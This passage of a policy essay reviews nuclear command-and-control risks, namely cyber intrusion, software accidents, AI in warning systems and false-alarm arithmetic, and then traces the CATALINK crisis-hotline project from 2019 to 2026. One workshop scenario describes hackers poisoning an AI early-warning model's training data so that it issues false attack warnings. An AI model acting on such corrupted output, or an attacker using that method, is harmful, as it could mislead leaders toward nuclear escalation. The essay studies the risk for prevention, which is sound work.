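In one of those scenarios, a state enters a rival's network only to gather intelligence, perhaps even to reassure itself that the rival has a credible deterrent. The rival cannot tell whether the intruder is preparing sabotage, and assumes that it is. This fear has some precedent in Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet command. Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it through espionage recalled that it sent "ice-cold shivers" down their spines.

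Lindsay calls all 21 routes very unlikely and ranks them by judgement, without calculating probabilities. An operation against NC3 would need long reconnaissance, rehearsal and knowledge of how the staff would respond to a fault, so he expects only nuclear-armed states to try. He sees the most risk where a small arsenal with weak cyber defences faces a strong intruder, as with North Korea and the United States.

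The difficulty of such an operation is only partly reassuring, because an intruder who wrongly believes it has succeeded will make the same tough demands as one who has. Lindsay lists this overconfidence as a separate route to war.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson 2019) is about how systems can fail without enemy action. Engineers have traditionally assumed that accidents begin when a component fails, so they calculate how reliable each part is and combine the results. Leveson argues that this method no longer works for systems with a lot of software, because parts that do exactly what their designers specified can still interact disastrously.

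The Mars Polar Lander is her clearest example. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, they sent brief false signals, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could make that substitution.

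Leveson's alternative starts with the actions that would be dangerous, such as enabling a launcher when there is no threat, and works backwards to find the circumstances in which they could happen. The US Missile Defense Agency used this method in 2005 to look for ways its interceptors might launch by mistake. Leveson gives a disguised example of a flaw that testing each part separately would not have revealed. Operators could switch off every rule for marking a radar track as inactive. The system would then treat old tracks as current, and one mistaken command could enable a launcher when there was no threat.

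Leveson wants designers to remove unnecessary complexity, replace software with hardware where the hardware is easier to verify, and keep AI out of NC3 because engineers cannot show that it is trustworthy. The two accidents support the first two recommendations better than the third, since both accidents involved ordinary software. Leveson also accepts that NC3 cannot keep avoiding software in critical functions, so a ban on AI would leave much of the problem in place.

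Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a June 2020 US Strategic Command instruction, released under the Freedom of Information Act, that still treats NC3 as a testable system. The instruction includes a figure for the reliability of command and control procedures, which may help planners estimate how many weapons would reach their targets. The figure would not help them anticipate an accident like the lander's, in which every part performed as specified.

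### New technology in China's command system

Kania examines what might happen if a state did put AI and other new technology into its nuclear command system. In 2019 China was adding submarines and bombers to a nuclear force that had consisted of land-based missiles, and it was building an early warning system almost from scratch. Its strategists worried mainly that their sensors would miss an attack, and they had less experience with false alarms than the Americans and Russians. Their writings called for "rapid reaction", which may mean launching on warning, before enemy missiles land, though Kania could not fully confirm this.

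AI might make such a system more stable. Researchers with links to the Chinese military were training algorithms to find patterns in satellite images and recognise targets on radar. If better warning convinced Chinese leaders that they would not miss an attack, they would have less reason to act on weak evidence. But an adversary might corrupt the data, and the software would have few examples to learn from. It might then report a false attack to a military that is more afraid of missing a real attack than of responding to a false alarm.

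The other technologies carry similar trade-offs:

- **Cloud computing** would let commanders combine information held by separate organisations, and the loss of one site need not interrupt access. It would also concentrate secrets in a system that an intruder might compromise.
- **5G** networks would carry data from many sensors quickly, with weaknesses that depend on how engineers design them.
- **Quantum communications** use particles of light to share encryption keys in a way that exposes eavesdropping, and might one day reach submarines underwater. The signals are fragile, however, and American experts doubted that they were reliable enough for nuclear orders.

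Kania's argument is weakest in connecting research to use. Her evidence comes from military textbooks, technical papers and company announcements, and she acknowledges that there was no unambiguous evidence of AI in China's NC3. China's leaders also keep tight control of their nuclear weapons, so they may be slow to delegate any of that control to software, although they might welcome software that helps them maintain it.

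### How likely is a warning to be true?

Sam Savage's contribution was about false positives, and the organisers demonstrated a calculator for them at the workshop. People tend to underestimate how often an alarm is false because they focus on how good the detector is and forget how rare the event is.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Savage. Suppose that at a given moment the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. In a million such moments there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. There would also be 999,900 moments without an attack, and these would produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

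99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

About 99 out of 100 alarms from a system that sounds 99% accurate would be false. A second sensor with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | Chance it is real after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
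| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |

The first column is difficult to fill in because nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day. Staff have to judge it, and in a crisis they will judge it to be higher. An alarm that they would dismiss in a quiet week could then seem as likely as not to be real, though the sensors have not changed. The last column also depends on the two sensors being independent. If both send their readings through the same faulty program, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of an attack.

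Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) had already built a fuller model of how American or Russian leaders might start a war by misreading a false alarm. They used fault trees, which map the combinations of events that lead to a disaster, and treated false alarms as random events with an average rate. Such a model can help compare ways of reducing the risk. It still needs an estimate of how often leaders would act on a false alarm, and no leader has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to one.

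### How much time does a president need?

With more time, staff could look for another explanation before anyone acted on an alarm. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Paul Davis (2019) argues that the United States could usually take that time. Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, supports nuclear modernisation and opposes further cuts to American strategic forces, but he suggests that planners assume a response to a surprise attack could wait many hours. He would allow launch under attack only as an option during extreme alert, never as the default.

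If Davis is right, much of the time pressure comes from policy. Missiles arrive in 30 minutes or less, but a president has to decide before they land only if the plan is to fire before then. A plan to absorb the attack and then respond would require leaders and communications to survive. He recalls that the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s expected the United States to be capable of massive retaliation even after a Soviet first strike.

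He would also require a second person, such as the defence secretary or congressional leaders, to agree to any first use of nuclear weapons unless Congress had already approved it. He cites the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, when Nixon was drinking heavily and sleeping little. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, particularly nuclear ones, unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, John Harvey (2019) wants much better conferencing so that leaders can consult allies and perhaps adversaries instead of taking what some call a "multiple choice test" of attack options.

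Davis's exception for extreme alert weakens the proposal. A false alarm is most convincing in a crisis, which is when his plan would again allow launch under attack. Waiting is also easier for the United States than for North Korea or Pakistan, whose leaders have less reason to expect that their weapons and communications would survive an attack.

### AI in nuclear command since 2019

American policy has not followed Leveson's advice to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, since Strategic Command wanted AI to speed up human decisions. Speed is useful if a president must respond within minutes, but it would matter much less under Davis's plan. A faster recommendation could also leave staff with less reason to question it.

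In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses the fear that a machine could order a launch, but not Kania's more immediate concern about software that helps people judge whether an attack is under way.

The AI of 2026 is far more capable than the systems Kania and Leveson were writing about, but there are still no real nuclear missile attacks to train it on. Engineers can measure a warning program's false alarms on ordinary days, but they have to rely on simulations and test launches to find out how well it detects an attack, and these may not resemble a real one. With the illustrative figures above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000, before a single alarm was as likely to be true as false.

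The neglect that concerned the 2019 authors has continued, according to *On the Precipice* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of AI and NC3 modernisation. It finds that scholars and policymakers still pay less attention to replacing the command system than to replacing the missiles, submarines and bombers.

Official promises of human control are also hard to check from outside. Bracken tells how the military assured Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary in 1961, that American nuclear forces were reliable, safe and secure. McNamara sent an assistant, Adam Yarmolinsky, to the weapon sites, where he found widespread violations of the rule that two people must always be present, inadequate locks on warheads, and live tactical weapons moving freely near the Warsaw Pact border. A similar inspection would be needed today to learn whether the human in the loop checks the software's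 warning or just passes it on.

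## The October 2019 workshop and the crisis hotline it developed

At the January meeting, Eric Grosse had proposed a link between national leaders that would be simple enough for their enemies to inspect. Experts from industry, government and universities met at Stanford for the third workshop, on 21 and 22 October 2019, to decide what such a link should carry, who would use it and how to build it. The Nautilus Institute and Tech4GS organised the workshop with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation hosted it, and MacArthur again funded it.

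At the workshop, "Antidotes for Emerging NC3 Technical Vulnerabilities", the organisers asked participants to examine how existing communications might fail and whether open-source technology, whose designs anyone can inspect, could supply a hotline that leaders would trust. Participants worked from "The Pitch", a proposal based on Grosse's paper, so they were refining a remedy that the organisers had already chosen. *Last Chance* (2020), the Nautilus Institute's report on the meeting, does not compare this remedy with a cheaper one, such as repairing existing hotlines.

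The report lists nine presentations. Grosse and Paul Bracken, who had both written papers for the January workshop, spoke about secure systems and attacks on communications. Brendan Green covered the theory and history of hotlines, and Salma Shaheen discussed shared norms among nuclear commands. Ron Minnich, Adam Wick and Devabhaktuni Srikrishna spoke about open-source hardware, mathematical checking of software and secure networks. Thomas Berson drew lessons from the Advanced Encryption Standard, which cryptographers from many countries had competed to design in the open. Alexa Wehsener spoke about deep learning in NC3.

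The case for a new link went back decades. In 1987 Ashton Carter had pointed out that the hotline between Washington and Moscow could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared each other's capitals. Bracken wanted the United States to distinguish attacks meant to cut an enemy's communications from those that cut them as a side effect.

### AI in the American system

Participants heard that American NC3 has more than 200 component systems, only 102 of them publicly known, and that about 39% were possible candidates for AI. It is unclear whether the percentage refers to all the systems or only the known ones, so the number of candidates could be about 80 or about 40. The percentage is an estimate of where AI might be useful and does not show that the military planned to install it.

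AI might recover a message from a hard-to-read signal, recognise images and voices, or spot anomalies in sensor data. Participants also discussed "dynamic targeting", in which software would use current information on weather, traffic and likely casualties to help choose targets during a conflict.

Participants worried most about deep neural networks, a many-layered form of machine learning known to produce false positives. Staff would have to keep testing, retraining and redeploying them, which takes a great deal of data. Participants also expected commanders short of time to rely increasingly on AI, and thought this made a dependable way of checking its advice more important.

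A hotline is an imperfect way to check a machine, because the person at the other end may have reasons to lie. It would help most when both sides want to avoid war and at least one has misunderstood something.

### The "bad model" scenario

Participants tested the idea on four imaginary crises. In one, "A Bad Model", a NATO aircraft on exercise accidentally fires several missiles, which hit Russian missile batteries in Kaliningrad. Russia takes this as the start of an attempt to seize its territory and puts its conventional and nuclear forces on alert. An American warning system that relies on several layers of AI then reports that the probability of a Russian counterattack is rising to an unprecedented level.

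The engineers who run the system cannot explain the warnings. A private company suggests that Russian hackers may have corrupted the AI by tampering with its training data. More and more people suspect a false positive, but nobody can settle the question in time, and there is no agreed procedure for asking the Russians.

Russia really has alerted its forces, so even a model that had not been tampered with would probably show a higher risk. The Americans have to work out how much of the warning is genuine, and they could not learn this by reading the program. Engineers could retrain the model on data they trust, but that might take too long to help in the crisis.

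The American president could send the Russian leader a message explaining that the launch was an accident, with flight-recorder data attached as evidence, which is why participants thought a hotline might need to carry images. Russia might then stand its forces down, and the warnings might subside. Asking about the tampering would be harder, because a Russian leader who admitted to it would expose an intelligence operation, and a denial would sound the same whether or not it was true. In this scenario, operational commanders would also need a secure line between them, which the initial design did not provide.

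The other three crises posed different problems:

- **Taiwan:** A clash that automated weapons helped to start destroys an American frigate and two Chinese submarines. Both leaders want to negotiate, but each fears that calling first would look weak.
- **Korea:** North Korea puts its forces on their highest alert and stops answering every official line. A private network tries to reach North Koreans through trusted intermediaries.
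- **Dirty bombs:** Terrorists may have hidden radioactive bombs in several capitals. The CIA has 48 hours to start negotiations without provoking the group into using them.

Participants concluded that an encrypted phone app such as Signal would probably be enough for the terrorists, since a quick and stable connection mattered more than secrecy. They chose a text link between national leaders as the use most likely to bring global benefits, but no hotline can make a government reply. Of the four crises, the link best suits Taiwan, although the main obstacle there is fear of looking weak, which better equipment would not remove.

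### How CATALINK would work

The organisers named the system CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". It would supplement existing hotlines and be used when satellites and undersea cables had failed, intruders had compromised the networks, or leaders no longer trusted the people running their official systems. It would carry text and possibly images and voice. Participants saw no need for video, because it uses a lot of bandwidth and people from different cultures could misread each other's body language.

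Each leader would have a Puck, a small, durable computer that can only be used to write, encrypt and read messages. Its processor would use RISC-V, an open standard, so each state could order the chips from a factory it trusts. Its software would be built around seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof that the kernel's code meets its specification.

Ordinary software becomes reliable because people use it, report faults and wait for repairs. Leaders would use a hotline too rarely for that. The discussion of verification included the remark, "You send one packet every five years, but it had better get there." A proof that software meets its specification does not depend on frequent use, but it cannot show that the specification is right. The software on the Mars lander Leveson described met its specification and still crashed the spacecraft. The seL4 proof also covers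 only the kernel, so engineers would have to verify the rest of the Puck separately.

When ordinary networks fail, messages would travel over the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System (ROCCS), a mesh network in which each relay can reach several others, so messages can go around a relay that stops working. The organisers favoured relays on ships, which they thought would meet the least resistance from regulators and be the hardest to knock out. The relays would exchange encrypted data constantly, so an eavesdropper could not tell when a real message went out. After Hurricane Katrina, a wireless mesh was the only network available in New Orleans. That is a useful precedent for a loss of power and cables, but it does not show that a mesh would work across oceans during a nuclear war.

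Two leaders could communicate only if they or their representatives had already met to exchange a secret key, which both Pucks would use to encrypt and decrypt messages. This would avoid the public-key methods that a future quantum computer might break. But it could require many diplomatic meetings, since nine users form 36 pairs and fourteen form 91, and each pair that wanted to talk would need its own exchange.

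Wehsener and Mishra (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications*, set out the path of a message. It includes a Broker, a device that connects the Puck to the networks and does the job of the "switch" suggested in 2020. Suppose that the American president wants to tell the Russian president that the Kaliningrad launch was an accident:

1. An operator starts the Puck and proves who is using it with a password and a physical security key.
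2. The president's text goes into the Puck, which encrypts it with the key the two governments share.
3. The Broker checks which networks are working. It uses the normal links if it can and ROCCS if it can't.
4. The Russian Puck decrypts the message and returns a receipt. A translator then puts the text into Russian.

The organisers estimated that all this would take about ten minutes if the receiving Puck and its operator were ready. A question and its answer could therefore take about 20 minutes, which is too slow to check an alarm if the president plans to launch under attack. The link would be more useful before a crisis reached that point, after a first nuclear strike, or if presidents planned to wait as Davis proposed. Pairs of states could save time by agreeing and translating messages such as "I intend to stand down" in advance.

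### The 2020 budget and timetable

| Work | Period | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puck prototype | 12 months | $10–12 million |
| ROCCS design and a prototype with fewer than 10 relays | Months 0–6 | $1–2 million |
| ROCCS trial with 100 relays | Months 6–12 | $7–10 million |
| Worldwide tests with 1,000 relays, then launch | Months 12–24 | $10 million |

The total comes to between $28 million and $34 million. ROCCS would start with nine users, the supreme commander of each nuclear-armed state, and could grow to fourteen by adding the five NATO states that host American nuclear weapons. If work had begun when the report appeared in May 2020, the network would have been running by mid-2022.

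This was very optimistic. The last stage allowed at most $10,000 per relay, including the engineers' pay, and the plan left the network's running costs to be estimated later. The Pentagon's FAB-T terminals, which had to meet only one government's requirements, took more than two decades.

### Objections to the hotline

Some critics thought a hotline did not belong in a discussion of NC3, which they understood as a state's control over its own weapons. The Nautilus Institute and its partners replied that NC3 has no agreed definition and that each state's system depends on those of its rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology's later *About CATALINK* describes the hotline as separate from NC3, as the critics had. Governments will probably find a separate hotline easier to accept, since few would want foreigners to help design anything that carries their nuclear orders.

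A leader might also suspect that a rival had tampered with the device. IST would therefore provide only a design, which each state would build with its own suppliers after hackers from around the world had tried to break it. For states that cannot make the parts, the 2020 report suggested a neutral manufacturer open to inspection. These measures would let a government trust its own Puck but would not protect it from a careless rival, because an intruder in either device could read both sides' messages.

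Grosse expected that keeping the contents of messages secret would be easier than stopping attackers from blocking the link or learning something from the pattern of its traffic. He saw no commercial market for such a system, so he wanted military engineers from competing countries to develop it together. They could begin with a less sensitive project, a public directory of encryption keys that their armed forces would run jointly.

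A leader might forget that the Puck exists, so the organisers proposed daily test signals, regular rehearsals and an aide who would keep it near the leader, as one already does with the American nuclear codes. Rehearsals would also expose faults that would go unnoticed if the device were rarely used. But participants saw a tension between reserving a system for emergencies and using it often enough for people to feel comfortable with it. If leaders used it for ordinary business, a message would no longer signal that the situation was grave.

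Participants feared that the project could become politically unacceptable because criminals and terrorists might copy a published design. They had no specific remedy. The danger seems modest, since anyone can already download Signal, which participants considered secure enough for many crises.

They also accepted that technology would not resolve mistrust between governments. Messages work best between people who already know each other, so they recommended regular meetings between the staffs who would operate the link. This is sensible, but the states that most need a hotline are often the least willing to hold such meetings.

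### CATALINK since 2020

Non-nuclear states became the project's main supporters, broadly in line with the 2020 report, which had named Germany as a strong candidate to champion the system and Switzerland as another possibility. Germany's foreign ministry provided a grant in July 2022, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The German Federal Foreign Office Commits Support* (2022). Both countries have since extended their support through 2027, according to the institute's *CATALINK* page.

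They also sponsored a workshop in London on 3 and 4 May 2023, with participants from at least seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Everyone agreed that existing crisis communications were inadequate and that CATALINK could be a helpful addition. But Wehsener and Mishra report that some participants wanted to update existing hotlines, such as the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries, before building a new one. Others feared that a system with many users would confuse the signals that states send one another.

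Some participants pointed out that a government may not want an open channel, because it benefits from keeping its adversary afraid. Several added that a hotline loses its value once a state has decided to go to war. These objections are more damaging to CATALINK than any doubt about its hardware, because leaders might choose not to use even a working system. Participants suggested pausing the technical discussion while the team worked out when leaders would use the system.

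A workshop in Geneva on 18 February 2026 gave a better argument for the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise in which four fictional nuclear-armed countries lost their undersea cables and then other links. The players increasingly struggled to tell deception from technical failure. Speakers also warned about AI-generated fakes of leaders, and participants recalled that a Russian prankster had posed as the UN secretary-general in a call to Poland's president. Text encrypted with a key exchanged in person would be much harder to fake than a voice on the telephone.

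No nuclear-armed state appears to have committed to CATALINK. The 2026 version of the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* lists only Switzerland and Germany as government backers and describes what will happen "once states express interest". At the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, the United States and the United Kingdom joined a group calling for "crisis-proof communication lines", but that did not commit them to CATALINK. Fifty countries supported a Swiss statement that praised crisis communication channels among other ways of reducing nuclear risk.

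Under the 2020 timetable, CATALINK should have been in service for about four years by now. Its prototype code is public, and the European Leadership Network and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have called the project "ready for evaluation by the nuclear-armed states". But IST's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) describes a "blueprint" and concedes that the political moment for it "may feel far off". In 2023 South Korea, Japan and the United States put a hotline between their national security advisers into operation three months after announcing it. That system was less demanding, and the three governments were allies that had already decided they wanted to talk.
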